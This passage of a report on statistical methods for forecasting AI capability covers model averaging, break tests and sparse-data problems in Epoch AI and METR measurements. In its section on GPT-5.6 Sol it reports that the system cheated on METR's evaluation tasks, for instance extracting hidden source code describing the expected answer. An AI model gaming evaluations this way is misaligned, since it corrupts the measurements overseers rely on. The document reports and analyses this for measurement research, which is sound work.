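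Anthropic attributes the gains to factors other than research accelerated by AI. This matters because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. The company counts only acceleration caused by AI, since more staff, better tools or more computing can also raise the pace. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold, but it was moderately less confident of this than it had been for earlier systems.

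Anthropic uses the overall pace of capability mainly to rule out AI-driven acceleration, which is unlikely if capability is not accelerating. If an acceleration is detected, its cause needs more investigation. This fits the simulated error rates, where not detecting an acceleration was much more informative than detecting one. Anthropic also has fewer alternatives than before. Its automated research tasks used to show that a system lacked skills needed to speed up research, but Mythos Preview exceeded the thresholds on all of them. On one programming task, for example, its best speed-up was 399-fold, and the company equates 200-fold with eight hours of expert work.

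Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 fits a line of about 13.6 points a year through its leading systems up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above that line, within the usual variation, while Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, equal to about five months of progress. This slightly favours a one-off gain in Mythos Preview over a faster pace for every Anthropic system. The evidence is weak because Anthropic announced the two systems nine days apart, so any help Mythos Preview gave its researchers had little time to affect Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also scored below Mythos Preview, so it did not change the record of best scores from which the company calculates the slope ratio.

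### Averaging over the date of the bend

Instead of reporting one ratio for each possible date, a forecaster can treat every date as a separate candidate model and use BMA. All bent lines with a given date have the same number of parameters, so BIC weights reduce to

weight of date τ ∝ P(τ) × RSS(τ)^(−n/2)

where RSS is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of AI systems, and P(τ) is the prior probability of the date.

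Epoch AI's published ECI scores provide a worked example. Between December 2021 and November 2025, 17 of the scored systems set a new record. The table below shows least-squares fits to those records, with equal prior probabilities for ten dates, one per quarter from January 2023 to April 2025.

| Date of the bend | Weight | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
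| October 2023 | 7% | 7.2 | 14.3 | 2.0 |
| January 2024 | 17% | 7.7 | 14.9 | 1.9 |
| April 2024 | 35% | 8.3 | 15.4 | 1.9 |
| July 2024 | 23% | 8.7 | 16.2 | 1.9 |
| October 2024 | 9% | 9.2 | 17.1 | 1.9 |
| January 2025 | 3% | 9.6 | 18.1 | 1.9 |
| Four other dates together | 5% | | | 1.7 to 1.9 |

April 2024 is the most probable date for the bend, but it has only about a third of the weight. The ratio hardly depends on which date is chosen, because every plausible date leaves many systems on both sides. However, the estimated ratio for each date has its own error. If there was a bend, and assuming normal errors, the true ratio has roughly a 40% chance of being above 2. This probability is more useful than knowing only that the best estimate is just below 2.

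Averaging also corrects for having searched for the best-fitting date. If the forecaster picks April 2024 because it fits best and then compares that bent line with a straight one, the BIC odds are about 23 to 1 in favour of the bend. Averaging over all ten dates lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, because most dates fit worse than the best one. If a bend and no bend are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a bend falls from 96% to 87%.

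These figures still leave out some important uncertainty. The three earliest systems have ranges that span more than 25 points each and appear to be 90% intervals or wider. Dropping these systems reduces the estimated pace before April 2024 from 8.3 to 4.4 points a year, which raises the slope ratio from 1.9 to 3.7. The starting date of the record therefore matters far more here than the date of the bend, and a careful forecaster would average over both.

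The estimated change of pace for Mythos Preview depends heavily on the date of the bend. Suppose, with invented weights, that a forecaster gives 50% to the old pace of 15.7 points a year with a one-off gain, 35% to a bend at Opus 4.5 and 15% to a bend at Opus 4.6. These weights turn the range of ratios from 1.86 to 4.3 into a distribution, with a 50% chance of no lasting change and a 15% chance that the pace has more than quadrupled. The average pace is 28 points a year, but more than a third of that comes from the least probable candidate, so the forecaster should publish the whole distribution. A full calculation would also include the error in each slope, which is very large for a bend at Opus 4.6.

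### A break in research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a narrower ability and found a much sharper change. It measured how well AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, the tested system proposes experiments, and a separate AI system, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. The researchers compared each system with the best attempt at each task from a pool of 24 human experts. Their main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If a system needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that takes the human expert 40 hours, its multiplier is 2.

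They used a Chow test, which asks whether two separate lines fit much better than one:

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/2] ÷ [RSS₂/(n − 4)]

RSS₁ is the squared error of the single line, and RSS₂ is the combined squared error of the two lines. The two lines need not meet, unlike the two parts of a bent line. The researchers calculated F for every release date with at least three systems on each side and kept the largest value. To account for this search, they repeated it on 3,000 simulated records without a break.

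The largest F was 26.5, for a break on 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. Fewer than one in a thousand simulated records gave a value that high. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it, a slope ratio of about 4.7.

Jaffe and Sherburn also show how to account for uncertainty about the date of the break. They resampled their tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the break again each time. It fell on 11 December 2025 in 48% of the samples, on the release of GPT-5.4 in 20%, and on another nearby release in most of the others. These percentages are not posterior probabilities, but a forecaster can use them much like posterior probabilities to average over dates. The 95% interval for the doubling time after the break is 1.7 to 5.0 months when the date can vary, and 2.3 to 4.8 months when it is fixed.

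The same experiments gave a different result on a second measure, the quality of the final result regardless of how much computing it took. This *performance multiplier* doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Its largest F was 7.2, also on 11 December 2025, and 12% of the simulated records without a break had an F at least that large. If the researchers had fixed that date in advance, an ordinary F-test on their 17 leading systems would have given a p-value of about 0.8%, assuming normal errors. Most of the difference between 0.8% and 12% probably comes from searching over dates.

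The performance and compute multipliers can disagree because, once results are good, matching even a small improvement may otherwise require much more compute. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30. Forecasters studying how fast AI could speed up research might care more about the compute saved, but those predicting how good the results will be have no clear acceleration to report.

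The break in the compute multiplier held up well when Jaffe and Sherburn changed their method. They normally compare older systems with GPT-4 and newer ones with the human experts or Opus 5.0, then link the comparisons into one scale. When they instead measured every system directly against the experts, the recent doubling time was still short. Dropping the two newest systems weakened the evidence most, though 82% of the resampled records still showed a break. However, only six leading systems came out before GPT-5.2. The evidence is strong for the eight tasks studied but much weaker for research in general, most of which lacks their quick, clear scoring.

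### Looking for a rising acceleration

Fitting a bent line tests for a change in speed, whereas *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) tests for a change in acceleration, which Orban calls a "jolt". If C is capability, its first derivative is the pace of progress, its second is the acceleration, and its third, C‴, is positive when the acceleration is increasing. His detector smooths the data, estimates the derivatives, and then checks the size, shape and duration of any peak.

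Orban tested it on simulated data at three noise levels. The last column below assumes, as before, that 10% of periods contain a real event.

| Noise | Real jolts detected | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% | 56% |
| High | 85% | 15% | 39% |

These rates look much better than those of Ho and colleagues, but the two simulations differed in their data and in the events to be detected. Orban did not test the detector on real AI capabilities and says that such a test must wait for suitable long-term data.

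Real data would be a harder test because each derivative amplifies the noise. With equally spaced scores and independent errors, the difference between two scores has an error 1.4 times as large as a single score's. The third difference, which needs four scores, has an error 4.5 times as large. Smoothing reduces this problem but also makes any change harder to date.

There is also a problem with the definition. Orban treats a positive third derivative as a sign of growth faster than an ordinary exponential. But for ordinary exponential growth, C = e^(kt), the third derivative is k³e^(kt), which is always positive when k is. A steady exponential therefore meets the criterion. The paper does include a better measure:

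J = C‴ × C ÷ (C′ × C″)

J equals 1 for every exponential of this form, so a forecaster could look for values clearly above 1. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative does not guarantee that doubling times get shorter, which is what most people mean by faster-than-exponential growth. Based on his simulations, AI forecasters have little reason for now to prefer this detector to a bent line on a logarithmic scale.

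### An error that both main measures may share

The ECI and METR's time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, but this agreement may not confirm that AI progress sped up. The tests behind both measures also changed as AI systems improved, and those changes could have caused both accelerations.

Many of the ECI benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning systems are especially good at. Adding such tests could raise those systems' scores on the index even if their other abilities improved at the old pace.

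METR's measure has a different weak point. Its task suite combines a collection of very short software tasks with one of longer tasks, and the time horizon began to grow faster at about the point where leading systems moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability rises steadily by 2 units a year. Doubling a task's length adds 1 unit of difficulty among the short tasks but only half a unit among the longer ones. The time horizon then doubles twice a year at first and four times a year later. A bent line fitted to this trend would give a slope ratio of 2, although ability never sped up.

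This objection has partial answers. The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so a new benchmark that separates systems more sharply should not create a bend by itself, provided its scores follow the assumed S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the S-shape. When they dropped random sets of benchmarks, the estimated pace of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 a year in 95% of cases.

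They also compared benchmarks with and without publicly reported results from leading developers. Estimated capability was 0.12 higher on the first group, equivalent to between two and three months of progress, but chance could easily explain the difference. All these checks concern the level of capability or its overall pace, so they don't show whether the slope ratio would hold with different benchmarks.

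WeirdML V2 is a single test, so newly added benchmarks cannot have changed its trend, and it showed no acceleration. That fits the objection, but it also fits Epoch AI's explanation that recent training focused on other kinds of task. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that accelerated rely on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. *TasteVal* uses new tasks, but it includes only two leading systems from before the first reasoning systems, too few to establish whether progress accelerated in 2024.

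A better check would recalculate the ECI's slope ratio with many different sets of benchmarks, including one that keeps the mix of skills constant over time. For METR's data, the forecaster could let difficulty rise with task length at different rates in the short-task and long-task collections. If the bends remained, the objection would be much weaker.

Until someone does this, alarms from both measures should count as only slightly stronger evidence than an alarm from one. With the assumed 90% detection rate and a 38% false alarm rate, one alarm raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to 21%. A second, independent alarm would raise it to 38%. But if the same change in the tests set off both alarms, the probability should stay close to 21%.

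## When predictors and weights change

A forecast that averages over candidate models can change sharply from one quarter to the next for three reasons. A predictor's relation to capability may have changed, which is called *predictor instability*. Researchers may have revised scores already in the record. Or one new AI system may have changed which candidate model fits best. The forecaster needs to know which of these happened, because giving old data less weight helps when a relation has changed but doesn't correct a faulty score.

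### The September 2024 backtest

Reasoning systems are the clearest case of predictor instability in AI so far. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning systems. Release date still predicts capability, but each year now adds more than twice as many points.

Ho and colleagues report that a line fitted just before that release would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. How far the forecast misses depends on how much of the data the line uses. In Epoch AI's table, which starts in 2023, five systems set a new record between March 2023 and June 2024. A least-squares line through those five rises by 2.3 points a year and forecasts a score of 131 for 7 August 2025, with a 90% interval from 126 to 137. GPT-5, released that day, has a score of 150.

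Using a longer record, from December 2021 to April 2024, gives a pace of about 8.3 points a year and a smaller error. Continuing at that pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 gives 139, which is still 11 points too low. Neither calculation is a true backtest, because Epoch AI estimated these scores using results that weren't available in September 2024.

A forecaster might respond by adding a predictor for whether a system reasons before it answers. However, Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, companies used more computing power while systems answered, trained them more heavily with reinforcement learning, and had them write out their reasoning. A yes-or-no predictor can't separate the effects of these changes.

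METR's time horizons also began to rise faster around February or March 2024, about six months before the first reasoning systems, according to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on LessWrong. Similarly, in Epoch AI's table, the best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a period of almost no growth with a fast rise that was under way before September. The early lack of growth may partly be measurement error, since the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130.

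### Why training compute lost force

Ho and colleagues' equation for capability is C = k log F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the training methods. A candidate model that uses only compute leaves out b. This causes little error while methods improve steadily alongside compute, but the forecast is too low when b starts to rise faster.

Suppose training compute grew fourfold every year (an invented figure). With Ho and colleagues' average k of 0.168, that growth would add 0.168 × ln 4, or about 0.23, to C each year. They found that C rose by 0.352 a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 a year afterwards, so compute would account for two thirds of the earlier gains but only one third of the later ones. A compute-only model fitted to the earlier period would have forecast about half of the later progress.

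The return to compute may also change. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The drop could mean that extra compute had become less useful, or it could be noise, because each family has only four systems. Their equation assumes a constant k, but they note that better methods could change it.

In a more recent case, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at the company, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a candidate model based on training compute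 would have missed it.

METR thinks that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research explains most of the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts METR's estimate at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. AI's help to researchers is therefore an obvious predictor to add, but outsiders can hardly measure it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

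### When researchers revise the scores

Until 3 March 2026, the curve fits behind the time horizons included a penalty on steep curves, which METR describes as a mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which lowered the 50% horizons of weak systems and raised those of strong ones. The strong systems' horizons lie near the long end of the task suite, where there is little data to constrain the curve. Removing the penalty therefore slowed the measured growth in horizons, though the AI systems had not changed.

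METR's note on its modelling assumptions also tests other reasonable choices.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken penalty | down by up to 20% for recent systems | generally up |
| Using another success curve | down by up to 35% for recent systems | up by as much as 100% |
| Using private tasks only | down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | down for many recent systems |
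| Capping task length at 8 hours | down 10–15% for recent systems | little change |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | down about 30% for leading systems (anything from 0 to 60%) | up about 20% (0 to 50%) |

METR thinks that these choices matter less than task selection, which often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its record, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the original results, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which made it cross 50% at a longer task length.

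The 40% drop on private tasks comes mostly from a handful of public tasks in machine-learning research. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than Opus 4.5, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7.2. If the best system a year earlier had a horizon of one hour (an invented figure), the horizon would have doubled every 3.3 months with the public tasks and every 4.2 months without them. That difference could easily change which growth curve fits best.

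Correcting for measurement error can also bring candidate models closer together. METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no noise. This correction narrowed the range of Opus 4.6's horizon across four success curves from about 8.4–11.9 hours to 6.8–7.9 hours. METR warns against taking the exact figures too seriously, but the narrower range suggests that part of the disagreement between the curves came from errors in the data.

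The ECI changes too, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together and each new result can shift the others. Gemini 3 Pro is at 153.99 in the edition that Epoch AI used to estimate the 2024 acceleration, and at 153.06 in the September 2026 table. Even a change this small can affect how candidate models compare. As an invented example, suppose one model predicted 152 for this system and another predicted 154, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. This system alone would give the second model a BIC advantage of 4.0 with the old score, but only 0.2 with the new one.

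METR changed its test again in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI systems remain weaker at tasks that need judgment; for example, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A predictor that works well for coding tasks may therefore work less well for the new suite.

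Keeping a dated copy of every dataset lets a forecaster separate revisions from new evidence. When a new edition comes out, the forecaster first refits the candidate models to the same AI systems with their revised scores, which shows how much the revisions change the results. The forecaster then adds the new systems, and any further change comes from the new evidence.

### How one new result can trigger an alarm

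In the invented example with models A, B and C, the combined chance of a score above 175 was 9.2%. Suppose a new result lowers B's BIC by 3 points relative to the other two. This happens if B assigned the result about 4.5 times (exp(3/2)) the probability density that A and C did. The table keeps each model's forecast fixed and changes only the weights.

| B's BIC relative to A and C | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Chance of a score above 175 |
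|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points lower | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 19% |
| Unchanged | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 9.2% |
| 3 points higher | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8% |

With a 10% warning threshold, the first row triggers an alarm and the others don't. A change of about a quarter of a point in B's favour would be enough to cross the threshold. In practice, refitting the models would also change their forecasts, and a high score would probably raise all three, so the real change could be larger.

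New systems changed an estimate in METR's work at Anthropic. Infobae reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased systems. But the choice of analysis mattered more than the new systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on that choice, and is 1.4 when it includes AI systems from all developers.

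### Letting old evidence fade

Ordinary BMA counts a prediction from years ago as much as one from last month. *Dynamic model averaging* (DMA) reduces the influence of older predictions so that the weights can adapt. Onorante and Raftery (2014), in *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window*, describe the two steps. When a new result yₜ arrives, each model's weight vₜ,ₖ is multiplied by the probability density that the model gave to the result:

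wₜ,ₖ = vₜ,ₖ pₖ(yₜ | earlier results) ÷ Σⱼ vₜ,ⱼ pⱼ(yₜ | earlier results)

Before the next forecast, the forecaster raises each weight to a power α, the *forgetting factor*, and rescales:

vₜ₊₁,ₖ = wₜ,ₖ^α ÷ Σⱼ wₜ,ⱼ^α

An α below 1 pulls the weights towards equality. *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model* (2022) explains that a model's performance i periods ago counts α^i times as much as its latest performance. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary BMA, and setting it to 0 gives equal weights.

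Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B start with equal weights. During a steady period, A gives each of 20 results 1.3 times the density that B does. The pace then rises, and B gives each new result three times the density that A does. The last column shows a different case, in which progress stays steady but a single outlier has ten times the density under B that it has under A.

| Forgetting factor | Odds in favour of A after the steady period | New results before B leads | Weight of B after one freak result |
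|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary BMA) | 190 to 1 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 113 to 1 | 5 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 8 to 1 | 2 | 56% |

With α at 0.9, the forecaster notices the change after two results instead of five. But the freak result raises B's weight to 56%. If B gives a jump a 27% chance and A gives it almost none, the combined chance is 15%, which sets off a false alarm if the threshold is 10%. Ordinary BMA would put the combined chance at about 1%.

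Onorante and Raftery use a forgetting factor of 0.99, which suits a long series but barely discounts old evidence over 20 AI systems. There is also no obvious unit of time for AI. If the weights fade with every release, four releases in one week discount old evidence as much as four spread over a year. Fading the weights monthly avoids this.

Onorante and Raftery used DMA to estimate the euro area's current growth rate from past growth and other indicators. From 2003 to early 2014, DMA's average error was 0.33 percentage points, compared with 0.67 for assuming no change from the previous quarter and 0.59 for a simple model based on the two previous quarters. DMA slightly underestimated growth at the bottom of the 2008–09 recession but recovered quickly. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* describes work by Koop and Korobilis in which the best predictors of inflation changed over time.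 Other researchers have applied DMA to exchange rates and health outcomes, but it seems that no one has published work applying it to AI capability.

DMA becomes slow with many predictors because it updates a model for every set of them in each period, and 25 predictors form more than 33 million sets. Onorante and Raftery keep only the models whose weight is a reasonable fraction of the best model's. At each step they also try adding one predictor to each of these models or removing one, so a predictor that was useless for years can return. Someone forecasting AI capability with four predictors can keep all 16 models.

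A weight that reaches exactly zero can never recover, because each new weight is proportional to the old one. Software prevents this by setting a minimum weight. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) shows that the method used to prevent zeros also affects how quickly the weights respond, so adjusting α alone gives only limited control over that speed.

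### Recent data and changing coefficients

DMA changes the weights on the candidate models, but the coefficients inside each model may also be out of date. The simplest remedy is a *rolling window*, which fits each model only to recent data. In early September 2024, a one-year window on Epoch AI's table would have contained four record-setting systems. A line fitted to them rises by 11.5 points a year and forecasts 143 for the day of GPT-5's release. That is 7 points too low, while the forecast from the line that also includes GPT-4 is 19 points too low.

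This success was partly luck. The ECI scores of those systems typically have a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the slope has a standard error of about 9 points a year, which makes fast progress barely distinguishable from none. At the start of March 2024, the same one-year window would have contained only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Its slope of 0.3 points a year would have predicted almost no progress just before progress sped up. AI researchers already use something close to a window when they fit a separate line to reasoning systems, although they choose the line's starting date with hindsight.

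Another remedy is to keep all the data but let the coefficients drift. Each candidate model then has *time-varying coefficients*. Before each new result, the forecaster widens the uncertainty about them:

new variance = old variance ÷ λ

where λ is a second forgetting factor, slightly below 1. The wider the uncertainty, the more the next result moves the coefficients. Full DMA combines this with fading weights, and *Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance* (2016) describes software for it. Some economists fade only the coefficients. They treat the choice of λ as one more source of model uncertainty, try a grid of values and update the probability of each.

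When Onorante and Raftery let the coefficients in their euro-area models change over time, the forecasts overreacted to the 2008 crisis and became less accurate. They suspect that the crisis had made new predictors relevant, rather than changing how the old ones worked. The rise of reasoning systems looks similar, since it involved inputs that earlier forecasts had left out. In that case, letting the coefficient on training compute drift would help the forecast catch up, but only by attributing the effect of the missing inputs to compute, and the forecast could fail again when compute growth changed.

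METR's tests also favour fewer free coefficients. METR compared several success curves by using each to predict AI systems' results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. The curve with one steepness for all systems predicted best, ahead of those with a separate steepness for each. No published AI forecast seems to have coefficients that drift continuously. Epoch AI fits two separate lines, which allow the coefficients to change only once.

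Averaging is a simpler compromise. *Forecast combinations* explains that combining models that adapt at different speeds can reduce the errors caused by a sudden change. A forecaster in September 2024 could have given equal weight to the line through all five systems and the line through the last four. The combined forecast would have been a score of 137 on GPT-5's release date. That is 13 points too low, but it is closer than the long line's forecast and depends less on four scores than the short line's does. Fixing the weights as equal also keeps one new result from changing them, though it prevents them from ever shifting toward the model that predicts better.

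### Resampling to see how far the weights move

Resampling shows how much the weights depend on the particular data used, though it doesn't make a forecast adapt. Researchers already use it on AI data, but to measure other kinds of uncertainty. METR resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks within the groups, then attempts at each task, and recalculates each time horizon. Epoch AI refits its ECI trend to 500 resampled sets of scores and combines the 500 forecasts into one prediction interval. Every refit uses a straight line, so the interval covers errors in the scores and in the slope but not uncertainty about which statistical model is right.

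Epoch AI checks its eight growth curves by dropping a few observations at a time. This comes closer to testing the choice of model, but it doesn't assign weights to the curves.

Forecasters can get a distribution for the combined probability of a jump by resampling whole families of AI systems several hundred times and recalculating the posterior weights each time.

In the A, B and C example, suppose that B's BIC relative to the others varies between resamples with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the variation is roughly normal and each model's own forecast stays fixed, 90% of the resamples give a chance of a jump between about 1% and 23%, and around 47% give a chance above the 10% threshold. The average over all resamples is slightly above 10%, compared with 9.2% from the original data. A forecaster should report that the decision is almost evenly balanced, and that planners who consider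 a false alarm even slightly less harmful than the threshold implies should already act.

Resampling draws only from systems already in the record. In early September 2024 the record contained no reasoning systems, so no resample would have included them either.

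## Forecasting from very few data points

Resampling can't add information that the data lack, and useful data on AI progress are scarcer than they look. Many AI systems have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but only 17 of them set a new record between December 2021 and November 2025, and a forecast of the best system depends mostly on those 17. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that METR's first hint that progress had sped up in 2024 was based on six data points.

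The evidence of faster progress at Anthropic depends on even fewer data points. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the company's public systems alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased systems make that explanation hard to defend. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, which finished training between July and October 2026. The choice between a one-off gain and a lasting acceleration therefore depends largely on three systems that outsiders can't test.

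### Related systems and repeated attempts

Like correlated forecasts, related AI systems carry less information than their number suggests. For n observations in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ inside each group, the *effective sample size* (the equivalent number of independent observations) is

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose five developers have each released four AI systems, and the errors of any two systems from the same developer have a correlation of 0.6 because they share a training recipe. The 20 systems then provide about as much information as 20 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 7, independent ones. If a forecaster treated all 20 as independent and found odds of 50 to 1 in favour of one growth curve, a rough correction would multiply the logarithm of the odds by 7/20, reducing them to about 4 to 1.

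Five developers are too few to estimate the correlation ρ well, so trying several values is better. The effective sample size is about 11 if ρ is 0.3 and about 5 if ρ is 0.9.

The tasks behind METR's time horizons overlap too. They fall into about 80 families of up to 20 similar tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

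Repeating a task adds surprisingly little information. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, the results of two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 2/3. METR's six attempts at a task then give about as much information as 1.4 attempts at different tasks, and even a thousand would give no more than 1.5 attempts' worth.

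### Too few long tasks

In January, METR (2026) expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. A strong system therefore fails too few tasks for METR to locate its limit, and the upper end of its interval is far above the estimate. *Time horizon limitations* (METR, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

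Medium-length tasks were also scarce. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best systems of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in the original suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but none of the six between two and four hours, most of which came from cybersecurity contests. Those failures pulled its estimated horizon below one hour. A developer could raise a model's estimated horizon a lot by training it on cybersecurity contest tasks, even without meaning to.

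The long-run trend is much more robust than any single horizon estimate. In a reply to the post, a METR employee showed that a quite different success curve still gives exponential growth. Another reader found a similar trend, with wider intervals, using a method that assumes no particular curve.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached the same conclusion after allowing for errors in the human completion times. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which could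 make the doubling time wrong.

Doubling a time horizon may also take more improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time tasks take humans. Difficulty for AI systems was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading systems crossed most of the flat range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had one of about 40 minutes. Part of the rapid growth in those years may therefore come from measuring progress in human time. By the same reasoning, the doublings since then have been harder to achieve.

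Some critics doubt that the horizon measures the right thing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of the researchers' peers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real research. He reports that the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Averaging over growth curves can't correct either problem, because every curve uses the same horizon data.

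### Three horizons for one system

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large the measurement error can be. METR (2026) tested Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public system it had run in its standard agent program. On one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts. The last column assumes that the horizon then doubles every 4.3 months, as in the straight-line reanalysis of METR's data.

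| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Horizon reaches 167 working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | November 2027 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | December 2026 |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | already reached |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

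The reanalysis's straight line gives a horizon of about 10 hours for late June 2026, assuming it counts a month as 730 hours. Sol is therefore an ordinary release under METR's standard rule, but more than four doublings above the line if cheating counts as success. Averaging over the four growth curves doesn't protect a forecaster from an error in Sol's horizon, because all four curves use the same value and their forecasts shift together. The error also changes the curves' weights, since a horizon of 270 hours would strongly favour the curves that accelerate.

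The forecaster can instead treat the scoring rule as uncertain and average over it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the standard rule gets 60% of the weight, leaving the attempts out gets 30%, and counting them as successes gets 10%. If the published intervals are roughly log-normal, the chance that Sol's horizon exceeds 24 hours is about 44%, compared with about 12% under the standard rule alone.

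A METR researcher had forecast a best horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*). Sol's horizon would fall below that range under the standard rule and above it under either alternative, so Sol alone can't show whether the forecast was too high or too low.

METR judged that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading systems, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable use of prior knowledge, but a forecaster can't then count Sol as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

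### When a jump has never happened

With so little data, the prior probabilities can determine most of the forecast. In an invented example, a jump is a release far above the earlier trend, and none of the last 20 leading systems was a jump. The observed rate is zero, but that doesn't justify a forecast of zero. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, the data rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is about 15% for 20 releases. The same arithmetic explains why METR thinks it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length to measure a horizon at 99% reliability.

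Suppose one candidate model treats jumps as fairly common and another treats them as rare. The forecaster describes each model's uncertainty about the rate with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. A Beta(1, b) distribution has a mean of 1/(1 + b). After n releases without a jump, it becomes Beta(1, b + n), and two simple formulas follow:

chance of a jump at the next release = 1 ÷ (1 + b + n)

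probability of n releases without a jump = b ÷ (b + n)

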